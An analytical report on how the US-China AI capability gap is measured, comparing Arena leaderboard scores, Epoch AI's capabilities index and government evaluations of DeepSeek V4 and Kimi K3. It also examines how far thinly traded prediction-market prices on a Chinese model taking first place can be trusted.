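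Developers can use this data to tune their models to Arena's users. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. This is good evidence that a model can improve on Arena without becoming more capable in general, though the experiment used a small model and an automated judge instead of Arena's voters.

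Most of the authors work or have worked with Cohere, which competes on Arena, and the paper acknowledges this. Arena disputed the findings, saying that the analysis contained errors and that a developer who submits fewer models than a rival isn't being treated unfairly. Since July 2025, Arena has given extra weight to votes on models that are shown less often. This partly addresses the complaint about unequal sampling, but it doesn't change which companies receive the users' requests. Arena has continued to allow private testing.

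In early 2025 these practices probably worked against Chinese labs, because most of their best models were open-weight and the heaviest private testers were American. They may have made a Chinese model slightly less likely to rank first than its quality alone would suggest. A Chinese developer that kept its model closed and tested many private versions would have the same advantages as Google.

### A gap of 2.7%

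Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 report that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It based this on Arena's text scores with style control on. In March 2026 the highest-scoring American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference was 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

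The percentage is arbitrary because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Arena adds 1,000 points to every score. Without them, the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the gap would be 8.4%. If Arena added 2,000 points, the gap would be 1.6%. Whichever number Arena added, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

Stanford HAI also says the gap stayed in single-digit percentages over the previous year, which covers a wide range of outcomes. A 9% lead over a model with 1,464 points is about 132 points, enough to win 68% of votes.

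The report's own figures show the gap almost closing in early 2025 and then partly reopening over the following year. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, with 1,400 to 1,405. Thirteen months later the gap was 39 points. An earlier edition's data put the February 2025 gap at 23 points, so the starting point depends on the version of the scores, and probably on the style setting.

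The report is also inconsistent about who led. According to its summary, models from the two countries "traded places" at the top several times from early 2025, and according to a later passage, DeepSeek briefly surpassed the best American systems. But in its comparison of the two countries, R1 trailed by 5 points at its closest, and the US lead shrank at times to "near parity". R1 shared first place in January 2025, which could explain a claim that it matched the leader, but not a claim that the lead changed several times. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the "traded places" claim in October, and a reader who relied on it would overestimate how often a contract on a Chinese first place could have paid out.

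### From test scores to months

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by combining many tests and expressing the gap as time. Its index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. For the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI, *D* is 145.4 and *α* is 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, has the same difficulty but an *α* of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%.

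Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published results. A model doesn't need results on every test, but it needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and doesn't use models' release dates or training compute.

The index's scale is as arbitrary as Arena's. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But the lag in months doesn't depend on the scale, because it is measured from the date an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Stretching the scale or adding 1,000 points to every score wouldn't change the dates. Epoch AI used this method to calculate its average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

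A single number can still hide large differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so this version of the index uses four. A Chinese model could similarly lead in one skill and trail by a year in another.

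SPAR Research (2026) compared 447 models in March and found that the gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

### DeepSeek V4: eight months or three to six

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, trails the frontier vary greatly with who chooses the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that it was about eight months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate of "approximately 3 to 6 months".

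CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory. It estimated a difficulty for each question and weighted five areas equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
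| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 was close to the American models on the three well-known public tests and far behind on the other three. CAISI gave V4 an overall score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving. Overall, V4 performed at a similar level to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

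DeepSeek's published results made V4 look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Those results may flatter V4, either because developers prefer to report tests on which their models do well or because public test questions end up in training data. SPAR Research found that developers' own scores are on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs.

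CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead in AI, but CAISI's method offers some protection against bias. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Its result is also consistent with Epoch AI's index, where V4 scores 149.2, just below GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

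But the eight-month lag was for one model, V4, which was not the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scores 151.0. The American frontier passed that level between October and November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five to six and a half months behind. CAISI described V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which does not rule out a better one that it had not evaluated.

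### After Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said America's commanding lead was "gone". It relied mainly on Arena, where Kimi K3 ranked first in web development and above Claude Opus 4.8 in the overall text table. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, also thought the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

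The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag using two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, for a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index, it scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 used a preliminary Epoch AI score of 155.5, but the later score of 157.3 is also between those two models' scores.

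The two indexes differ partly because coding and multi-step agent tasks make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi K3 was unusually strong at both. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general capability because it estimates each test's difficulty from the data, but it isn't precise. Its 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. An American model first reached 154.7 seven months before Kimi K3's release, and one first reached 159.7 less than three months before it.

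*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing institutes, covers only cybersecurity. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 real software flaws, the best models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

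| Measure, July 2026 | Kimi K3 compared with the best American models |
|---|---|
| Arena, web development | First place |
| Arena, overall text | 21 points behind; would win 47% of votes |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch AI index | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 39%, against nearly 90% |
| Simulated network attack | 17 steps of 32, against 28.5 |

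Kimi K3 looks strongest where people judge the appearance of a web page and weakest on long technical tasks with a definite right answer. The technical tasks probably matter more to governments worried about cyberattacks or automated research. A company choosing a cheap model to build websites would reasonably look at the web page ratings.

The model narrowed the gap. A lag of around five months is near the low end of Epoch AI's range since 2023. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar trend in the British institute's earlier work, which put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind later. But those figures compare open models with closed ones, and some of the best Chinese models are closed.

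Estimates continued to diverge in the autumn. China Daily reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The article doesn't explain the calculation, but it must differ from Stanford's, which gave 2.7% in March. On Arena's overall table, the gap had returned to 39 points by late November, the same as when Stanford called it closed. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that month that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

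### Questions about the size of the gap

Few forecasting questions have been about the lag itself. The clearest was the 2023 Metaculus question, which measured the lag in training compute rather than capability. Forecasters expected the first Chinese model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to come 11.6 months after the first Western one, and gave a 0.9% chance that China would reach that threshold more than a year before the West.

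After Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel asked, "Will there be any Chinese Fable-level models by March 2027", and defined that level as a score of 160 or more on Epoch AI's index. Its forecasters gave this a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%. One participant in the discussion expected Chinese models to reach that level if trends continued, but thought a shortage of chips might prevent it.

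Kimi K3's 157.3 is less than three points short of the 160 threshold, or a little over two months of progress at 14 points a year. scaling01 gave Fable 5 a score of 160 in July, but Epoch AI later put it at 162.5 as more results came in. A Chinese model could therefore meet the definition with a score of 160 and still be weaker than Fable 5. Epoch AI changed its statistical method again on 4 November, which could move the scores further.

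A fixed threshold also reveals little about the gap on the day a model reaches it, so Sentinel's question could resolve Yes while the American lead was growing. On 19 April 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* considered 170 to 175 the most likely range for the year's top score, at 28%. If the top score falls in that range, a Chinese model with 160 points at the end of the year would be 10 to 15 points behind, or about nine to thirteen months at the usual pace.

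scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag that such questions can measure. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and for Kimi K3 it was about five months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The second figure is more useful to someone who wants to know when a dangerous capability will become widely available, but it is a forecast and depends on future chip supplies.

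A better question would ask how many months before the end of 2027 an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score on Epoch AI's index. The rules would have to specify the version of the index and the date of the scores. Manifold's market uses the latest official scores at the end of the year and lets whoever settles it adjust them if their meaning changes. This is flexible but makes disputes more likely.

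The answer to such a question would distinguish cases that a first-place contract treats alike. Polymarket's December contract pays nothing whether the best Chinese model is one point behind or 39. It would pay in full for a brief lead, even if the model was five months behind on harder tests. A forecast of the lag would also change if a Chinese lab went from twelve months behind to four, which could matter a great deal to policymakers even though it might barely affect the lab's odds of taking first place.

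## How much a thinly traded price says

In 2026, Polymarket offered a contract on whether a Chinese company would have the best AI model by the end of the year. On 18 May, Yes cost about 8 cents. Orrery put total trading since the contract opened at $10,800 and waiting orders at $11,200, with a bid-ask spread of 2 cents. Two days later, Struct counted 140 traders and 597 transactions averaging about $22 each. On 3 June, ClearMarket recorded $22 of trading in the previous day.

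Quoting such a price as "an 8% chance" assumes that traders would have corrected it if it were wrong. They would do so only if the gain were worth the cost, and it often isn't for a small contract that resolves far in the future.

### Two prices for almost the same event

In late April 2026, the highest bid for Yes on Polymarket was 13 cents and the lowest offer was 15. On Kalshi, they were 16 and 17 cents. The midpoints were 14 and 16.5 cents, so Kalshi's traders appear to have been 2.5 percentage points more optimistic about Chinese labs.

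If the two platforms offered the same contract, a trader could profit from the price difference without taking a view on China, which is called arbitrage. The trader would buy Yes on Polymarket for 15 cents and No on Kalshi for 84 cents, because the best bid for Yes on Kalshi is 16 cents. The pair costs 99 cents, and if both contracts end the same way, exactly one of the shares pays $1, for a gain of 1 cent. The opposite trade, Yes on Kalshi for 17 cents and No on Polymarket for 87, costs $1.04 and loses 4 cents.

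Fees would come out of that cent, and the trader would have to leave 99 cents in the contracts for about eight months to earn it, a return of about 1.5% a year. A thousand pairs would cost $990 and earn $10.

Nor is the profit certain, because the two contracts have different rules.

| Polymarket result | Kalshi result | Payout on the pair | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $1 | +1 cent |
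| No | No | $1 | +1 cent |
| Yes | No | $2 | +$1.01 |
| No | Yes | $0 | −99 cents |

The loss in the last row could happen if a Chinese model tied for the highest score and Arena listed it first, because Polymarket's contract requires a strict lead and Kalshi's goes by rank. A 1% chance of that loss is enough to cancel the expected profit, unless the lucky mismatch in the third row is also possible.

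Price differences like this also occur in much busier markets. Rothschild and Pennock's *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets* found that for months before the 2012 US presidential election, people could buy a contract in one market and sell the same contract for more in another, including in some highly liquid markets. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of arbitrage on Polymarket, describes finding and using such gaps as technically difficult, especially at scale. The April prices are therefore weak evidence that the two groups of traders disagreed. It is safer to say that both markets priced the chance at roughly 13% to 17%.

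### The cost of waiting

A trader who buys No has to leave the money in the contract until it settles. On 18 May, the Polymarket contract had 227 days left. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the most that a certain $1 at the end of the year was worth that day was

1 / (1 + 0.04 × 227/365) ≈ $0.976

Someone certain that no Chinese model would lead should therefore have paid at most 97.6 cents for No. If other people were willing to pay 2.4 cents for Yes, because they enjoyed the bet or overestimated the chance, the sceptic had no financial reason to push the price lower. Yes could stay near 2.4 cents even if its true chance was zero.

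The same cost of waiting affects traders who think the chance is small but real. If everyone believed it was 5%, a Yes share would be worth about 4.9 cents to them and a No share about 92.7 cents. With a 2-cent spread around 8 cents, Yes would cost 9 cents and No 93. Neither would be worth buying, so the market could keep showing 8% even if no trader believed it. But the cost of waiting can't explain the whole price, because anyone who put the chance below about 4.7% would still have gained by buying No at 93 cents.

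Waiting costs also affect comparisons between deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) combines the prices of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines into one forecast of the date. On 18 May, Yes cost 2 cents in the June contract on a Chinese lead and 8 cents in the December one, which suggests a 6% chance that a Chinese model would first take the lead in the second half of the year. But at 4% a year, waiting could support a price of about 0.5 cents in the June contract and 2.4 cents in the December one, so the longer wait could account for up to 1.9 of those 6 points.

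The effect of interest becomes very small near the deadline. On 5 December, with 26 days left, it was at most 0.3 cents. It also can't explain why Robinhood still listed Kalshi's equivalent contract for 2025 at 3 cents in mid-December 2025, since two weeks of interest would account for only about 0.15 cents. A buyer of No at 97 cents stood to earn 3% in two weeks, before fees. Either traders thought there was a real chance of a late upset, or too few of them thought a few dollars were worth the trouble.

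Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, made this argument in a formal model and tested it on a large set of transaction prices. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to a contract's expiry, meaning that events priced at 20 cents happened about 20% of the time. For distant events, contracts on unlikely outcomes were priced too high and those on likely outcomes too low.

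### Whose probability it is

Even with no spread and no wait, a price need not equal the average trader's belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005) shows how far apart the two can be. In its model, traders have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs, don't mind risk, and bet everything on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 14 cents, the midpoint on Polymarket in late April, each $1 contract takes 14 cents from a Yes buyer and 86 cents from a No buyer. The market therefore balances when 14% of the money is on Yes, which means 14% of traders think the chance is above 14%.

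That condition leaves the average belief open. If the other 86% of traders think the event is impossible and the 14% think its chance is barely above the price, the average is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. If the 86% think the chance is just under 14% and the rest are certain of a Yes, the average is about 26%. For any price *p*, the average belief lies between

p² and 2p − p²

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a worst case because most people don't bet everything they have. They assumed instead that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, in a form that economists call logarithmic utility. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* then buys

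y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

Each trader buys Yes shares if their belief is above the price and No shares if it is below, in proportion to the difference. The two sides have to balance, so the price settles where these differences cancel out, at the average belief. If richer traders have different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is weighted toward the richer traders' beliefs.

With other plausible attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over 10 percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices match the average less closely when they are near $0 or $1, when beliefs vary widely, or when something limits trading. The contracts on Chinese labs have had low prices and small order books, and people disagree strongly about China's progress. A gap of one or two points would also matter more at 8 cents than at 50.

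The direction of the error is uncertain too. In the model, when traders are fairly relaxed about risk, prices are too close to 50 cents, which makes unlikely events look too likely. When traders are cautious, prices are too extreme. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared the prices of American football games with the stated beliefs of about 1,320 contestants per game and found that prices were slightly too extreme.

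*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Manski's result a red herring. It argues that supporters of prediction markets claim only that a price predicts events well, and that Manski had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. This is a fair point for someone who wants a forecast, but it matters less for someone who quotes the price as evidence of what "traders believe" about China.

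### Do unlikely outcomes cost too much?

Gamblers have long lost more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts, from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept the shares until settlement. Whether they found the bias depended on how they averaged the results.

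| Method of averaging | Shares under 10 cents | Shares at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every group of related contracts counts equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

The first figure for cheap shares is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. The third counts each group of contracts once, which reduces the influence of large groups. It has the opposite sign because large groups tended to have worse returns on cheap shares. The monthly best-model contests are large groups, with 25 contracts in January 2026. The contract on any Chinese company is not part of a group, so there is less reason to assume that its Yes shares are overpriced.

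In the technology category, cheap shares lost 20.7% on average when contracts were weighted equally and 18.9% when dollars were, though the second estimate is again compatible with no loss. If an 8-cent share lost a fifth of its cost on average, its true chance of paying out would be about 6.4%. This is a reasonable rough adjustment, but the data don't justify treating it as a rule.

Buyers of cheap shares can also lose money on average even when the shares win at least as often overall as their prices imply. Counting each contract equally, cheap shares paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet the average return was negative. A pricing error of half a percentage point loses the buyer of an overpriced 1-cent share half the stake on average, but earns the buyer of an underpriced 9-cent share less than 6%.

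The study weakens the idea that tied-up money is the main cause of the bias. In some groups, Polymarket lets traders use the same dollar to back several outcomes, since only one can win. Creating a Yes and a No share for each of three candidates would otherwise take $3, but with shared backing, $1 can create a Yes share for each. If the cost of capital kept cheap shares overpriced, losses should be smaller where traders need less cash. Instead, they were larger, at 25.8% with shared backing and 9.8% without, counting every dollar equally. The two sets of events differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that sharing makes prices worse, but it doesn't fit well with Page and Clemen's explanation.

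With every contract weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31.2% on cheap shares, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. An extra cent adds 12.5% to the price of an 8-cent share but only about 1% to that of a 90-cent share. Some of what looks like poor forecasting is therefore the cost of trading immediately.

Other recent work is also mixed. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a forum post on 7,661 resolved markets, found good calibration at the extremes and an overall Brier score of 0.025. But contracts correctly priced at 2.5% would average almost the same score, even if pricing them took no special insight. A commenter objected that the post compared outcomes with the midpoint of each price range. If most contracts between 0% and 10% trade at 1%, about 1% of them should resolve Yes, and comparing that with 5% would wrongly suggest a bias. *Time-Varying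 Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that the bias in weather contracts changes with the time left to settlement, so a single correction for all cheap contracts would often be wrong.

### Millions of dollars on companies that didn't win

The group contests have far more trading than the contract on any single Chinese company. In January 2026, traders exchanged $29.0 million in Polymarket's best-model contest. The busiest contract, at $7.5 million, was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also makes AI models, followed by the French developer Mistral at $7.3 million. Traders exchanged $2.1 million on Z.ai, whose Yes shares cost almost nothing, and Accrue lists only $1.7 million for Google, the winner. A month earlier, according to Accrue, Microsoft's contract drew $8.7 million and finished at zero, while the contract on Google, which won, drew $4.2 million.

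The $2.1 million is weak evidence that well-informed people had studied Z.ai's chances. When Yes costs 0.1 cents, the No buyer supplies 99.9 cents of every $1 contract. If the full $2.1 million had gone into new contracts at that price, Yes buyers would have put in only about $2,100.

The No buyers needn't have known much about Z.ai either. Someone who buys No at 99.9 cents one week before settlement earns 0.1%, which is about 5% a year if they can keep repeating the trade. That trader can treat No on Z.ai as a way to earn interest on cash, and only has to judge that Z.ai won't suddenly jump to first place. Across Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases at 90 cents or more made up 43% of the money spent on shares in resolved markets, while purchases under 10 cents made up only 1.2%.

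A trade in one company's contract can also reflect a view about another company. When a group of contracts shares collateral, a trader can convert a No share in one company into a Yes share in each of the others, so someone who buys No on Z.ai may want Yes on Google. Volume also counts repeated trades, so $100,000 that changes hands 21 times adds up to $2.1 million.

Some volume may come from wash trading, in which a person or a coordinated group takes both sides of a trade to make a market look busy. Estimates of how common this is on Polymarket vary widely. *Whether Is Not When* flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets it studied. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), which covers 600 markets and 6.4 million trades, found a median of 0.97% per market and a maximum of 22.2%.

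The methods explain much of the difference. *Whether Is Not When* first scores each account by the share of its trading in markets where it closed its position before the market ended. It then repeatedly averages each account's starting score with the scores of its trading partners. An account that always closes its positions early keeps a score of 1 if it trades only with accounts that do the same, but falls to 0.5 if all its partners score zero. This can reveal a ring of accounts passing shares among themselves. The *Anatomy* study doesn't look for such rings and calls its estimate a lower bound.

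Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used a third method, removing purchases by accounts that dealt mostly with very few others. An account that split its trading evenly between two partners would just reach their cut-off. This excluded 17.7% of accounts but 3.9% of the money. The share of wash trading in the Z.ai contract is unknown because none of the three studies gives a figure for it.

### More trading and better prices

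A thinly traded price may be no less accurate than a heavily traded one. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) studied TradeSports, an online exchange where people bet on sports and financial events, using prices and orders recorded about every 30 minutes from March 2003 to October 2006. He took contracts that settled within a day and sorted them by spread, size of waiting orders and total trading. The prices of the more liquid contracts were no better calibrated, and they were worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

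Tetlock's explanation is that some people leave orders standing without allowing for news. Suppose a trader is offering to sell Yes shares at 9 cents when a strong Chinese model appears. Better-informed traders will buy them, and the price won't rise until they have bought all the shares on offer. Many such orders make a market easy to trade in but slow to react. Standing orders that other traders accepted while news was arriving lost money on average, as we would expect if Tetlock is right.

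The study left out contracts with less than $100 of trading, less than $100 of orders or a spread above 10 points. The Chinese contract would have passed all three tests in May, but its $10,800 of trading had built up over a much longer period, and its outcome was seven months away instead of a few hours. Tetlock's result is therefore good evidence against assuming that higher volume makes prices more accurate, but weaker evidence that a small market on a distant outcome is reliable.

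Two recent studies also found problems in busy markets or with large trades. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked purchases by how much the same contract had already traded. Cheap shares lost 28.7% in the quarter of purchases with the most prior trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three quarters. Le (2026) found in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets had more compressed prices, meaning prices closer to 50% than the outcomes justified.

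Extra traders may bring information or just enthusiasm for a popular bet, and the volume figure doesn't show which. But the price does seem harder for any one trader to move when more people are in the market.

### Moving a price on purpose

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested whether they could manipulate prices on Manifold, a play-money platform. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Their trades contained no information, so well-functioning markets should have reversed the price changes.

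The markets did so only in part. The difference between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Some traders probably corrected the price, while others took it as evidence and adjusted their beliefs.

Markets with an above-median number of traders reversed 33% of the price change caused by the experimenters' bet within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question was also on Metaculus, which gave traders an outside forecast to compare with the price, reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others. Both differences are only weakly significant. The average market had 27 traders when the experimenters placed their bet. The Manifold market on whether a Chinese developer would match o3 had 15 traders when it stood at 20%, so a single confident bettor could have moved its price for weeks.

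In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets with real money, moving a small market's price by 4 points cost an average of $15.72. Traders again reversed part of the change, perhaps faster than before, but a clear difference remained after six days.

The results don't transfer exactly to Polymarket and Kalshi. On Manifold, the price stays where the last trade left it until somebody trades again. Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, where a buyer can use up the cheapest offers and sellers can replace them within minutes. The experiment also left out markets that were expensive to move, which removed many with prices near 0% or 100%.

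Some attempts at manipulation fail quickly. A commenter on the forum post *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity* describes a Manifold market where someone pushed the price up, but it was back at 4% the same day. That market had 78 traders, far more than most markets in the experiment. The commenter also admits that subtler attacks might work better.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm, even when nobody attempts it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) found in laboratory experiments that managers who merely suspected manipulation made worse decisions because they ignored useful information in the prices. An official who dismissed every thin market on principle would make the same mistake.

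### Traders who know something

A price can also move because someone trades on private information, such as a new model's unpublished Arena score. Kalshi bans insiders from its contract, but a ban is hard to enforce where traders don't use their real names. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a way to measure leaks of information into prices, argues that easy worldwide access and pseudonymous accounts make blockchain markets unusually open to insiders.

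Insider trading usually makes a price more accurate, but a market as thin as the one for the Chinese contracts probably attracts little of it, because insiders can't make much money there. Suppose an insider could buy 5,000 Yes shares at an average of 12 cents before sellers withdrew. The shares would cost $600 and bring a profit of $4,400 if a Chinese model took the lead, which is a small reward for risking a job at a leading lab. Even if an insider did trade, an outsider looking at the price chart couldn't distinguish that purchase from the same one made by an optimist with $600 to spare.

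Statistical tests have trouble with this as well. One test randomly reverses the direction of a trader's bets many times. Someone whose actual profits beat nearly all the random versions probably has skill. But *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) points out that the test does not show where the skill comes from, and that no statistical method can establish whether a particular person had secret information.

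Data are often missing too. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to apply *ForesightFlow*'s measure to 18 markets on the US-Iran conflict, but only one had all the data needed for the calculation.

### When a thin market can still be accurate

A defender of thin markets could reply that these contracts don't need hundreds of traders because they are unusually easy to check. Arena publishes its table, so a trader needs no special knowledge to see that the best Chinese model is 39 points behind. If Yes cost 30 cents with a week left before the deadline, one attentive person could make money by selling it.

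Some evidence supports this. Page and Clemen found that prices were well calibrated near expiry, and Rasooly and Rozzi's markets corrected more fully when traders had an outside forecast. Christiansen (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, ran small markets in summer 2006 and found them very well calibrated once participation passed a minimum level. They also priced unlikely events well, although over half of the traders rarely traded.

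The reply is most convincing for large errors shortly before settlement, and less convincing for small ones, such as a price of 3% when the true chance is 1%. Someone who knows the true chance can buy No at 97 cents and expect to gain 2 cents a share. On 500 shares that is $10 before fees, and few people would spend an evening reading contract rules for that amount.

A public table also shows only models that Arena has already listed. A contract that pays if a Chinese model leads on any day before the deadline depends partly on releases that outsiders can't predict and on chance in a new model's first few thousand votes. The current table is therefore of little use for predicting the outcome with seven months left, as in May 2026, but almost decisive with a few days left and a gap of 39 points.

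### What to check before quoting a price

Readers can look for signs of each of these problems on the contract's page or in its rules. The table uses the Polymarket contract as it stood on 18 May 2026.

| Check | On 18 May 2026 | Effect on the quoted figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 2 cents | Give a range of about 7% to 9% |
| Depth | $11,200 in waiting orders | An order of a few hundred dollars might move the price |
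| Recent trades | None in 24 hours | The price may be out of date |
| Rules | Strict lead in the overall text table, style control off, at any time in the period | State the event, because "best AI model" is too vague |
| Time left | 227 days | Up to 2.4 cents may reflect the cost of waiting |

Depth is the hardest item to judge from a single total, because most of the money may be far from the current price. Ten thousand dollars of offers to sell Yes at 50 cents would not stop a buyer pushing the price from 8 cents to 15. The useful figure is the cost of moving the price by, say, 5 points in each direction.

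A trading app may show only a summary of the rules, so they need checking at their source. In its terms for contracts on the top AI model, Kalshi states that its instructions for finding the leaderboard are not binding and that it may clarify them at any time. It also ignores any revision to the leaderboard after the contract expires, even one that corrects a score.

With these details, a report on 18 May could have said that Polymarket traders were bidding about 7 cents and asking about 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a Chinese company takes sole first place in Arena's text table by the end of 2026, and that nobody had traded the contract in the past day.

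## What the resolved questions show, and what they leave out

Twelve questions about Chinese AI progress (one covered every non-democracy) have a usable forecast and a known outcome. Two come from Good Judgment Open, a public site where people state probabilities without betting. The site's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) offered "A Chinese organization" as one of six answers for Arena's text leaderboard on 22 May 2026. In December 2025, forecasters gave that answer 5.7%. A month later, they gave the same answer 10% for 13 November 2026.

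The table gives one forecast for each question. "Final" means the last figure on the platform's page.

| Type | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute bar | Frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | 85%, final | Yes | 0.023 |
| Low compute bar | Frontier lab in China before 2026 | 83%, final | Yes | 0.029 |
| Low compute bar | Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81%, final | Yes | 0.036 |
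| Top three | Chinese model in Arena's top three within 12 months | 30%, final (January 2025) | Yes | 0.490 |
| Benchmark | Chinese developer matches o3 on one of six tests by early February 2025 | 20%, before R1's release | No | 0.040 |
| Benchmark | Chinese model beats 25.2% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 23%, 12 July 2025 | No | 0.053 |
| Beating a rival | Chinese model above all OpenAI models on Arena, end of March 2025 | 26.1%, 12 March 2025 | No | 0.068 |
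| First place | DeepSeek, end of February 2025 | 5%, about 30 January 2025 | No | 0.003 |
| First place | Any Chinese company, at any time in 2025 | 40%, after R1's release | No | 0.160 |
| First place | Any Chinese organisation, 22 May 2026 | 5.7%, December 2025 | No | 0.003 |
| First place | Any Chinese company, by 30 June 2026 | 2%, 18 May 2026 | No | 0.0004 |
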